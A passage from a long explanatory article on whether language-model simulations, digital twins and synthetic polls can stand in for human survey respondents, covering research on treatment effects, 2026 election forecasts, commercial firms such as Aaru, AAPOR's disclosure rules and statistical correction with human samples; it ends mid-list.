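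Other work from 2026 is closer to the Columbia result. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from the backgrounds and pre-2023 answers of people in a long-running Dutch panel. They tested the personas on answers the same people gave after the models' training data ended. Adding the earlier answers brought the overall distribution of responses closer to the real one, especially on stable attributes and values. It was of limited use for predicting individuals, and it didn't recover how each person's answers fit together. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could work out people's personality scores from texts they had written. Many models had low average errors because their estimates stayed close to population norms, and GPT-4 was the most convincing exception.

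### Which measure matters for which use

Twins used to estimate what a population thinks should be judged on the average, the spread and the links between their answers, rather than on individual accuracy or correlation. Company A's twins, for example, get the city's average exactly right with a correlation of zero. In the Columbia studies, the average twin response missed the average human one by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error you would expect from asking ten random people. Park and colleagues' richest twins did better than demographic personas on spread and links. Their answers varied 87% as much as real ones, compared with 70% for demographic personas. The average correlation between pairs of attitudes was 0.21 for the richest twins, 0.36 for demographic personas and 0.12 for real people. This closes more than half of both gaps, but Pew's poor results with twins built from survey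 profiles are a reason not to assume the remaining error is harmless.

A council that can get a thousand residents to sit through a long interview could ask them about the entry fee directly. Twins make more sense for putting many later questions to people who have already been interviewed. They also underrepresent any group that was underrepresented in the interviews. Only 2.3% of the people in the interview study had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and people with little education are among those whom the Columbia twins matched worst.

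A campaign deciding whose doors to knock on, however, needs to rank people by how likely they are to be persuaded, so correlation across people is the relevant measure, and Company B has the better product. Someone who wants this electrician's actual answer should compare raw accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. On GSS questions, those figures are about 73% and 59%.

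A delegate, which acts on a person's behalf, has to meet a higher standard, and this use has the least evidence behind it. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% figure covers recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, but not live conversation, the judgement of people who know the person well, or how the person changes over time. The interviews didn't help in the economic games, which are the closest these studies come to decisions with consequences. No twin built by prompting predicted people's choices there better than the average choice would have.

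A delegate would also repeat its mistakes. When Park and colleagues ran the same twins twice, the twins' survey answers matched about 95% of the time, compared with 80% when the people themselves answered twice. Someone who is undecided about the fee would therefore get a delegate that consistently takes one side.

Suppose the five invented residents vote, and anyone who answered 4 abstains. The real result is two for, two against and one abstention. Company A's twins produce the same result, although they reverse the votes of the shopkeeper and the student. Researchers judge a digital representative by whether the collective outcome stays the same, so it could pass the test while casting the opposite vote to the one two of the people it represents would cast.

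## Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers usually test silicon samples and digital twins on what people already think. A council choosing between versions of an entry fee also needs to know what a change would do, for example whether support would rise if the money paid for buses. Researchers call this a treatment effect:

effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it.

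In an experiment, researchers measure the effect of a change by assigning people at random to a group that gets the change or a control group that doesn't. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so apart from noise, any difference in their answers comes from the change.

A simulation can be good at estimating opinion and bad at estimating effects, as these invented figures for the bus promise show.

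| | Support without the promise | Support with the promise | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 42% | 47% | +5 points |
| Simulation A | 52% | 57% | +5 points |
| Simulation B | 44% | 44% | 0 |

Simulation A is ten points too high both times, so the errors cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Simulation B is never off by more than three points, so it would look like the better poll, but the council would conclude from it that the promise was worthless.

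Something similar happens with real data. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models imitate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly worse than the roughly 23 points for simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

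Li and Ji then looked for a better prompt the way a practitioner would, by checking which one best matched the control group's answers. The best match, a prompt that showed the model answers from similar real people, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In one case the error rose from 8 points to 44.

The largest errors were in predicting what people did rather than what they believed. Among the participants, belief in climate change was only weakly related to taking action (a correlation of 0.11). Among the people GPT-4o-mini simulated, the correlation was 0.39, and a prompt that made the model reason from a psychological theory raised it to 0.75. A simulation with this fault would overestimate how many residents who thought the fee was fair would take the bus. Larger models might do better, but users would have to test how well they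 predict effects to find out.

### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known favourable evidence comes from survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 of these experiments, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, for their 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. All used nationally representative American samples, and the original researchers had registered their plans in advance. Hewitt's team had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans in each condition, then took the difference in answers between conditions as the predicted effect.

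The predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. Some of the published results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the team separately analyzed studies that were still unpublished and couldn't have been in it. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so memorization can't explain the result.

Anthis and colleagues note that the predictions did much worse on field experiments, which measure behaviour in real settings, and on how effects differ between demographic groups. A council would care about both because it wants to know who will stop driving as well as who will say they approve.

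The predicted effects were also too large. Gui and Toubia (2023) point out in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that GPT-4's raw predictions were further from the actual effect sizes than human forecasters' were, despite the high correlation. They add that the Columbia digital twins, which were fairly accurate about individuals, reproduced only about half of the effects in 11 experiments.

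This kind of exaggeration does not lower the correlation. Suppose the bus promise really adds 5 points of support and a discount for night workers adds 2, while the simulation predicts 15 and 6. The simulation still ranks the bus promise first, so the council can use it to choose between the two. But if the council adds the predicted 15 points to the current 42% support, it will expect a majority of 57% and get 47%. Dividing every prediction by three would fix this, but the council would need results from real people to know that three was the right number.

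### What false positives do to a screening test

A prediction method also has to be able to show when an idea won't work. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) re-ran 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Participants in these experiments read about an imaginary situation and said how they would react. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. But where the human study had found no significant effect, the simulations produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time.

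So a significant result was about as likely when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one. Suppose a city has 100 ideas for making the fee more popular, of which 50 work and 50 do nothing, and it keeps every idea that gets a significant result. The table compares the best and worst of Cui and colleagues' rates with a conventional human experiment, which detects 80% of real effects and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no effect.

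| Screening method | Working ideas kept | Useless ideas kept | Share of kept ideas that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, best rates | 40.5 | 34 | 54% |
| Simulation, worst rates | 36.5 | 41.5 | 47% |
| Human experiment | 40 | 2.5 | 94% |

The city would have done about as well by choosing ideas at random. At the worst rates, it would have done slightly better with the 22 ideas the simulation rejected, of which 13.5 would be expected to work.

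This may slightly understate the models' accuracy, because some of the original studies were probably too small to detect a real effect. But the simulation would be a good filter only if most of the null results were wrong for this reason.

Li Ning, who led the research, has a more likely explanation in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. Human participants are distracted and differ from one another, while repeated calls to a model are nearly the same participant each time. The differences within each group are therefore too small, which matters because a significance test compares the gap between groups with the standard error,

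s × √(2/n),

where s is the spread of answers within a group and n is the number of people in each. Take a meaningless gap of 0.1 on a seven-point scale, with 100 people per group. If s is a realistic 1.5, the standard error is 0.21 and nobody would notice the gap. If the simulated answers have a spread of only 0.3, the standard error is 0.04, and the same gap is significant. Simulating 10,000 people per group would make it significant even with a realistic spread. Since anyone can add more personas for a few dollars, statistical significance in simulated data means very little.

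A more sensible way to use these simulations is to rank ideas by predicted effect size and test the top few on people. Results from Hewitt and colleagues suggest this can work, though how well may depend on the subject. According to Hullman and colleagues, predicted and real effect sizes correlated at only about 0.5 in Cui and colleagues' experiments, even though those had all been published and the models could have read about them. The models did especially badly on race, gender and ethics, where they tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. A council would be asking this kind of question if it wanted to know whether residents would resent an exemption for a particular group.

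### When changing the price changes the shop

Gui and Toubia found a problem with the simulated experiments themselves. They asked GPT-4o-mini to play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at one of 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price, and to say whether it would buy. They put the same question to about 1,000 Americans. Among the Americans, purchases fell as the price rose. In the simulation, purchases first rose and then fell, so a shop relying on it would wrongly expect to sell more by raising a low price.

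To find out why, they had the model fill in other details of the scene. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time, the price of a rival product and the number of days before the product expired. These are reasonable guesses, because a shop that charges a lot for cola probably charges a lot for the alternatives. But an experiment on price has to hold everything else constant. A real participant's past purchases don't depend on the price shown in the survey, but the model makes up a simulated customer's past purchases partly based on that price.

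Statisticians call this confounding. The researcher wants

P(purchase | do(price)),

the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price, with "do" marking the intervention. The model may instead give P(purchase | price), the chance of a purchase in the sort of situation where that price is normally found. With the entry fee, a prompt that mentions a $15 charge could suggest a dense city with frequent trains, and one that mentions $3 a small town. The council would then be comparing support in two different cities. More capable models don't remove the difficulty, because the same prompt can stand for either question, and no model can give the right answer to both.

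Describing the situation more fully only partly solves the problem and can create new ones. Adding demographic details improved the results but didn't fix them. When the prompt also included the price of a rival product, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola, for example, if it cost no more than the rival, and never if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, but the model gives it too much weight once the prompt mentions it. When Gui and Toubia gradually increased the number of personal traits in the prompt from 14 to 30, the error fell at first and then rose again.

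Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. Researchers hide the design from human participants so that they won't try to please the researchers, but in their new prompt Gui and Toubia explain that the price is drawn at random from a given range and that the customer doesn't know this. The new prompt reduced the error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, they also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so some of the improvement may come from that change.

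They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The table gives the average error in the predicted share of people who would buy.

| Model | Tested with the design hidden | Tested with the design explained |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 53 points | 40 points |
| Fine-tuned, design hidden | 13.4 points | 12.8 points |
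| Fine-tuned, design explained | 13.0 points | 11.3 points |

The first figure is very bad, since a program that always answered "50%" could never be off by more than 50 points. Most of the improvement came from the human data. Explaining the design mattered more when some of the training data didn't come from experiments. After Gui and Toubia mixed in records of Amazon purchases, the error rose to 23 points with the design hidden throughout, but was only 12 with the design explained throughout.

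### Centaur and other models trained on experiments

If data from 40 groceries help that much, data from hundreds of experiments might produce a general simulator. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, such as gambling games and memory tests. They claim that the resulting model, Centaur, can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

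Binz and colleagues first tested their model on people whose choices weren't in its training data. It assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models psychologists had built for each task. (These figures convert the paper's average log-likelihoods into probabilities.) It also did better than Llama on new kinds of experiment. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar game with magic carpets, another added a third option to a game with two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

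In most of these tests, Centaur saw all of a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 turns. People notice after several turns and switch machines. A rule that always predicts "same as last time" will be right on nearly every turn, because people rarely switch, but a simulated player following that rule would never switch.

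When Centaur played alone, it showed only a weak tendency to switch machines on average, and in some runs it stuck with the losing one. Llama predicted the next choice less accurately but behaved more realistically when it played alone. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of this kind, and reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in a game where exploring can lead to better rewards later. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that, unlike people's choices, Centaur's didn't depend on the number of turns left. The teams measured different features of behaviour, so both findings could be right. The critics' test is closer to how a model would be used for policy, because a council has no record of how its residents behaved under a fee that doesn't exist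 yet.

Another test changed the wording of moral scenarios by a few letters. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him". People condemned it, giving an average rating of −2.9. When "shame" became "shave", their rating rose to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.9 to −3.8. Centaur also responded differently from people to such rewordings. The meaning of a policy often depends on small words too, such as whether a fee applies "to" or "except to" residents.

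Part of the dispute is about whether Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism of thought. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) is more favourable. It describes how researchers used Centaur as a benchmark, improving a simple, readable model of a task until it predicted almost as well as Centaur did. A policymaker doesn't need the explanation. Namazova and colleagues agree that a simulator only needs to produce realistic behaviour, but they argue that Centaur fails to do this.

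Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, worked with material closer to policy. They trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 survey experiments in politics, economics and other fields. On studies the models had never seen, the best model's answers were 26% closer to the real spread of answers than they had been before training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. When the training data included some versions of an experiment, the improvement on the remaining versions was 71%. The city could therefore try three versions of the fee on real people and use a model fine-tuned on the results to estimate the response to a fourth.

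Their measure, though, compares simulated and real answers within each condition, not the differences between conditions. Perfect answers in every condition would reproduce the experiment's effects exactly, but Li and Ji's results show that more accurate answers may not make the predicted effects more accurate.

### Forecasting an effect without simulating anyone

Newer models still have this problem when they simulate citizens. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with experiments that recorded people's faces as they dealt with pointless paperwork. With cultural details in the prompt, GPT-5 correctly identified the three main emotions for Germans. No model included fear in the top three for mainland China, where the experiments had found it. The comparison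 covers only one scenario at a university, and face-reading software may not measure quite what "fear" refers to in a model's answer.

Predictions are better when researchers ask a model to forecast the experiment directly. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system that predicted the outcomes of 276 economics field experiments with 78% accuracy, though it did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known publications, so a model's training data might have included reports of some of them.

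Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, largely avoided that problem by testing models on results released after their training data ended. The models made their forecasts from the plans that economists had registered for their studies, nearly all of which were randomised. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations, or about 4.1 points.

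Most of the exaggeration had also gone, with each extra point of forecast effect corresponding to about 0.86 of a point of real effect. Better models may be part of the reason, but the question also changed. Vivalt asked for an average that allowed for uncertainty, which lowers the forecast when the forecaster isn't sure that a policy works. A simulated resident's response to a persuasive leaflet doesn't include this adjustment.

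This is strong evidence that AI can help a council predict the effects of a policy, but the method uses no personas and no simulated public. None of these studies tested both this method and simulation on the same experiments, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The forecasts also depended on detailed research plans, and longer plans tended to produce better forecasts, so a council would have to specify its trial almost as carefully as if it meant to run it. Most of the studies measured people's responses within a trial, so it is unclear how people would behave once a permanent fee had changed their expectations (the Lucas critique) or their neighbours had started to object.

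The models also gave useful estimates of how uncertain their forecasts were. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A council with ten versions of the fee and money for two trials could therefore use the ranges as well as the averages to choose which versions to test. In Vivalt's data, choosing the top tenth of options by the upper end of the range instead of by the average would have changed between 21% and 40% of the choices, in favour of options that might turn out much better than expected.

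## Election forecasts and commercial synthetic polls

Vivalt could trust the models' forecasts of economic trials because the results came out after the models' training data ended. Few tests of simulated voters have met that condition. If a researcher uses a model to simulate how a thousand Pennsylvanians voted in 2020, the state's result is almost certainly in its training data, so the total may be right even if the model has little information about the voters.

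*Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) used Llama-3 and GPT-4o to predict votes in Germany's 2017 election, whose results were probably in both models' training data. Without extra training, the models made enough mistakes to suggest that they weren't just reproducing memorized results. But the researchers couldn't rule out that memorization helped somewhat, and they called for tests on elections held after a model's training ends.

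Forecasting an election that hasn't happened yet removes this doubt. If the researchers also finalize their forecasts before the vote, they can't adjust the prompt until it produces the known result. The model may still have been exposed to early polls of the race, but so has any human forecaster.

### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight ran such a test on 14 competitive Senate races in the November 2026 election. Morris, Leff and Enns started with a table of 21 million kinds of American adult (Simulmatics had 480) and adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. They drew 1,000 personas per state and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol give the probability of each persona's vote. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election, then compared them and the same day's polling averages with the preliminary returns.

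They measured the error in the margin between the two main candidates as a root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Like a poll's total error, it combines bias (here the average lean towards one party) with noise. The last row of the table shows the error with the bias removed.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Winners called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
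| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

The polls did better on every measure. The number of winners called correctly is the weakest evidence, because the difference is only one race and guessing each race by coin toss would get nine or more right about 21% of the time.

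The errors are more informative, but 14 races on one day are far from 14 separate tests. Most of them share the same national surprise, which in 2026 favoured the Democrats. In six of the closest races, every final poll that missed by more than five points had understated the Democrat, as Stevenson (2026) found in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*. If the errors in any two races have a correlation of ρ, then n races tell us about as much about a method's average lean as

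n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The lean accounts for between a third and a half of the squared error in Verasight's test, so 0.4 is a reasonable guess for ρ. With that value, 14 races are worth about 2.3.

The comparison also depends on the direction of the polls' error. The simulation leaned 1.9 points further towards Republicans than the polls did, which hurt it in a Democratic year. If the polls had instead missed by 3.8 points in the Democrats' favour, with everything else unchanged, the simulation would have leaned towards the Democrats by only 1.9 points. Its typical error would then have been 6.3 points, against 6.4 for the polls. The test is good evidence that simulated voters didn't beat polls in 2026, but weak evidence about how the two would compare over many elections.

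The errors suggest why the simulation leaned Republican. It was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, who have no firm party loyalty or recent vote for a model to rely on. Personas that match the 2024 electorate may largely reproduce that year's result and so miss a swing. The simulation got the direction of most divides between groups right but understated their size, as in Verasight's earlier survey tests.

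This result suits Verasight's business, and Morris is involved with FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls and excludes synthetic ones, as Krugman (2025) mentions in *After the Dem Sweep*. However, the firm froze its forecasts, compared them with polls from the same day and documented its method. Final polls would have been a harder standard. Stevenson found that the final *New York Times*/Siena polls missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points in the six closest races, though Emerson's missed by 7.15 in the four it polled.

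### Errors in the other direction

An academic forecast of the 2026 House elections was wrong in a different way. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The personas then worked out in stages whether to vote and for whom, as psychologists think people do when they answer survey questions. The forecast, which Political Science Now reported, put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

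The House polls may have understated the Democrats, but even if they did so by 3.8 points, as the Senate averages did, the simulated margin would still be about six points too large. Jonaitis and colleagues acknowledge a "leftward bias" and say that a single week of simulated answers can't settle how well the method predicts. Compared with simpler personas, the extra detail moved the estimate in the right direction, towards the Democrats, but much too far.

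One careful simulation of the 2026 midterms leaned right and another leaned left. The bias depends on how researchers build the simulation, so users can't correct for it by subtracting a standard "AI bias".

The forecast also depends on the model. *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (University of Salford, 2026) reports a test that James Ransom and Richard Whittle ran on the day of a parliamentary by-election in Makerfield, in north-west England. They gave six models the same briefing and the same simulated voters. The models' forecasts for Reform UK, a right-wing party, ranged from 38.5% to 80.5% of the vote, and four of the six predicted that it would win the seat. Reform received 34.5%, and Labour's Andy Burnham won with 54.8%. GPT-5.4-mini came close, giving Burnham 60.7%, but nobody could have known beforehand to trust it over the others.

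The full simulation had 42,265 voters, and a real poll of that size would have a sampling error of about half a point. The personas were crude, with sex, age, ethnicity and household deprivation but no past vote, and the researchers told the models to do very little reasoning. Makerfield is therefore a poor test of the best available simulation, though a fair test of a simple one. The models reproduced the usual differences by age and sex, but missed Burnham's personal popularity and the tactical voting against Reform, which decided the contest.

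Some of these problems appear even when models are not given personas. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used predictions that other researchers had collected from models almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. The models predicted what share of voters would tell an exit poll that they viewed each candidate favourably. All nine model versions compared overestimated Kamala Harris's popularity. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was above 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions.

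Internet access didn't reliably help, even though it would have let the models look up the polls. These are old models answering simple prompts, and Parikh and colleagues don't present them as the best that AI can do. Still, the result qualifies the encouraging lesson from Vivalt's economic trials, because it shows that asking a model for a forecast instead of a simulation doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

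### Aaru's forecasts and claims

Companies already sell simulated electorates. The best known is Aaru, a New York startup valued at $1 billion, which gives each simulated person a demographic profile and the news that such a person would probably read. In 2024 its co-founder Cameron Fink predicted that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election, according to Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's forecasting site. Fink has also called Aaru's method faster, cheaper and "still more accurate" than polling.

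Aaru's public record doesn't support the claim about accuracy. On 2 November 2024, three days before the election, Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning. Silver Bulletin gave her 48.2% that day, and one election can't show which of two similar forecasts was better. On 4 November, Aaru had Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost.

Al-Sibai's *Political Pollsters Are Trying to Save Money by Polling AI* quotes Fink's reply: "A coin flip is a coin flip." He added that Aaru was "within the margin of error" and so had done well. He is right that neither result refutes a forecast near 50%, but such a forecast also can't show that Aaru beats polls. A margin of error describes the random variation from sampling respondents, and Aaru had no respondents. A later report by Aaru and the consultancy EY gives two examples of a simulation coming closer than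 a survey to a real outcome, but neither was a prediction made in advance.

Ben Warner, co-founder of the British company Electric Twin, makes a better case, arguing that academics' failures don't show what a company can achieve with more money and time. His firm averages several predictions for each simulated person, made with different models and prompts. He showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which this method reproduced survey results more accurately than a recent academic one. Verasight gained almost nothing from combining two models, but Electric Twin also has its customers' own data. Warner doesn't claim that his system predicts votes better than polls do, but he thinks it would help to model turnout.

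Campaigns are already interested in simulations. Key (2026) reports in *It's kind of like magic* that the British company Prime Radiant is building a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. Joseph Wright, co-founder of the startup Semilattice, told Key that the public will come to trust simulations as it trusts weather forecasts, by repeatedly seeing them prove accurate. But weather forecasters publish their predictions in advance, and companies could do the same before every election.

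### The maternal-health "poll"

In March 2026 Axios, an American news site, reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The story didn't mention that this finding came from a simulation by Aaru. After criticism, Axios added a note to the story (*Olivia Walton*, 2026) describing Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm".

The think tank Heartland Forward had commissioned the work. Its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) presents findings about "Americans" and "respondents", such as 88% who see maternal mortality as a serious problem and 52.6% who trust physicians. At the end, it explains that Aaru simulates individuals and claims that Aaru's approach, unlike polling, isn't subject to bias. Heartland Forward's press release described the method as "simulation-based polling" that surveyed adults across the country. A journalist in a hurry could easily miss that the respondents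 were simulated.

The figures on personal experience are stranger than those on opinions. Nearly 60% of the simulated respondents reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, rising to 67.7% in rural areas. Simulated people have no pregnancies or relatives, so these numbers are a model's estimates of how common the experience is. But they look like accounts from real people, and the summary cites them as evidence that rural communities are worse affected.

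In July the same organisation's maternal-health project commissioned a poll of 1,001 real voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) gave the dates, sample size and margin of error. Of those polled, 77% said maternal health needed to improve, and 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. The questions differed from Aaru's, so comparing the results wouldn't measure the simulation's accuracy. The poll took five days, so a campaign on this subject could get answers from real voters within a week.

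That spring, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people. A random sample of 487 real people would have a margin of error of 4.4 points, compared with 5.1 points for 373. But the agents make up 23% of the total, so if their answers are ten points off, they move the result by 2.3 points, which can cancel the apparent gain in precision. According to Silver Bulletin, even Warner doesn't find this approach particularly defensible.

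### Gallup's research programme

Some established pollsters are testing simulations before they publish any results from them. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe Gallup's partnership with Simile, a company founded by three of the researchers behind the thousand-person interview study. About 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Gallup uses the interviews and survey answers to build digital twins, then compares the twins' answers with its panel's.

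The early results were close enough for Gallup to continue, particularly on questions related to the interviews. Marlar and Ritter give no error figures but promise to publish the results. Gallup plans to measure how accuracy falls as questions get further from the interview topics, and how quickly twins go out of date. How quickly they go out of date matters a great deal for elections, and a company that sells access to a fixed set of twins needs to know this too.

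Gallup says it won't use simulated answers in its published population estimates or to replace people in its tracking surveys. It sees more promise in using them to test draft questions and explore ideas before a human study. YouGov, which sells digital twins of its panel members, has real members check the simulated results and warns that twins used alone "risk producing misleading insights". Both firms own large human panels, so continuing to rely on people also suits their business.

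### Why poll averages exclude synthetic polls

A polling average works because different polls make partly different mistakes. If k polls each have an independent error of size s and share a bias b, the typical error of their average is

√(b² + s²/k).

If nine polls have independent errors of 3 points and no shared bias, their average has an error of 1 point. A shared bias of 3 points raises that error to 3.2 points, and adding more polls can't bring it below 3.

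FiftyPlusOne explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that simulations are likely to share errors because they draw on similar text, assumptions and earlier polls. Adding personas provides no new information about the public, so an average weighted by sample size could give far too much weight to a simulation of 50,000 people. Simulations could also create a feedback loop by learning from polls that contain simulated answers. FiftyPlusOne therefore excludes both fully synthetic polls and partly synthetic ones like the Public Sentiment Institute's.

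Human polls also share biases, as the Senate races showed, so the difference is one of degree. Once a simulation has a track record, a forecaster could use it to estimate the simulation's error and treat the simulation as a separate source instead of another poll. That would address much of the statistical objection, but not FiftyPlusOne's other reason, that a poll is a way of asking people what they think. The site accepts that simulations may become very accurate, perhaps soon, but would still not call them polls.

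Silver Bulletin excludes the Public Sentiment Institute's polls because it classes the firm as amateur. Silver also argues that a model might use past patterns to estimate the views of young Black men who voted for Trump, but only interviews with real people will reveal whether those views have shifted.

### What researchers now have to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, changed its rules three months after the Axios story. In its summary of the proposals, AAPOR (2026) gave the growing use of AI as a leading reason. Its members adopted the new version of *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. Under the code, simulated people aren't "participants", and researchers shouldn't use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that AI created. When they release results, they must also:

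- state whether AI generated the sample, and describe how it generated the responses;
- tell readers clearly that not all participants were human, if the sample mixes the two;
- give the number of human responses;
- name the tasks that AI performed, and explain at what steps researchers checked its work;
- acknowledge the limitations of any AI tools.

Under these rules, Heartland Forward's title would not have been allowed, and the Public Sentiment Institute would have had to separate its 373 people from its 114 agents. An AAPOR task force has also produced a disclosure tool, which accompanies Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues' *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026). The Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, is working out how its code applies to simulated respondents, as Courtright explains in *Code in Action*.

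AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow its code, but only its members have pledged to, not the journalists who report the numbers. The disclosure rules also don't require the figure a reader most needs, which is how far the simulated answers were from those of real people. Researchers only have to describe how they checked the AI's output or state that this information is unavailable.

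## Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

A council can measure how far simulated answers are from its residents' own by asking some residents the same question. It can then subtract this error from the simulated results.

### Three ways to use simulated answers

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies. In validate-then-simulate, a researcher checks that a model's answers match people's in some studies and then relies on the model alone in the next one. A city that found a model accurate on parking charges and bus fares might use it for the entry fee without surveying anyone. In simulate-then-validate, the city would simulate thirty versions of the fee, survey people about the three that look best, and base its decision only on the survey.

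The remaining strategy is statistical correction, in which the city asks the model and a human sample the same question and uses the human answers to remove the model's error from the estimate. Hullman and colleagues call this "statistical calibration", which is different from calibrating an agent-based model by tuning its parameters.

Simulate-then-validate is the least risky approach, but it works less well when effects are small, as they are in much of social science. Hullman and colleagues cite simulated bargaining and auction experiments in which the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects. They suggest that researchers publish their simulated rankings alongside the human results, so that others can learn how useful such rankings are.

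### Why a good record is not a guarantee

They mainly argue against validate-then-simulate. Their argument builds on Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), who worked out in *Large Language Models* when economists may use a model's output in place of human measurements.

One condition is that there is no "training leakage", meaning overlap between the test material and the model's training data. Such overlap makes past elections a poor test of simulated voters. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to test on material newer than the model.

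The other condition is that the model's errors don't distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even small errors can distort it. If 60% of bus passengers and 40% of drivers support the entry fee, a model that predicts 63% and 37% is only three points off for each group but overstates the gap between them by 30% (26 points instead of 20). In a demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet a regression that used them was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

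A researcher could check the second condition only by collecting the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace. Ludwig and colleagues therefore conclude that simulated subjects can "amplify" a human sample but not fully replace it. When they used models to label texts in finance and politics without a human sample, changing the model or the wording of the prompt altered the size of the estimated relationships, and sometimes their direction.

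A good record can still support a conclusion about new questions, but only if the researcher can say how the old and new questions are related. One way to establish this is to list all the questions in advance, then draw a random sample from the list. If the council is considering 60 versions of the fee, it can pick 15 at random and survey people about those. The model's average error on the 15 is then a fair estimate of its average error on all 60, even if the model has memorised some of the answers. This average doesn't show how large the error is on any one version.

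### How many people a model is worth by itself

Researchers can also use a record of past results to set a realistic margin of error. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) starts from past questions that resemble the new one and have human results.

1. For each past question, take the first k simulated answers and calculate a confidence interval, as a pollster would for k real people, but somewhat wider.
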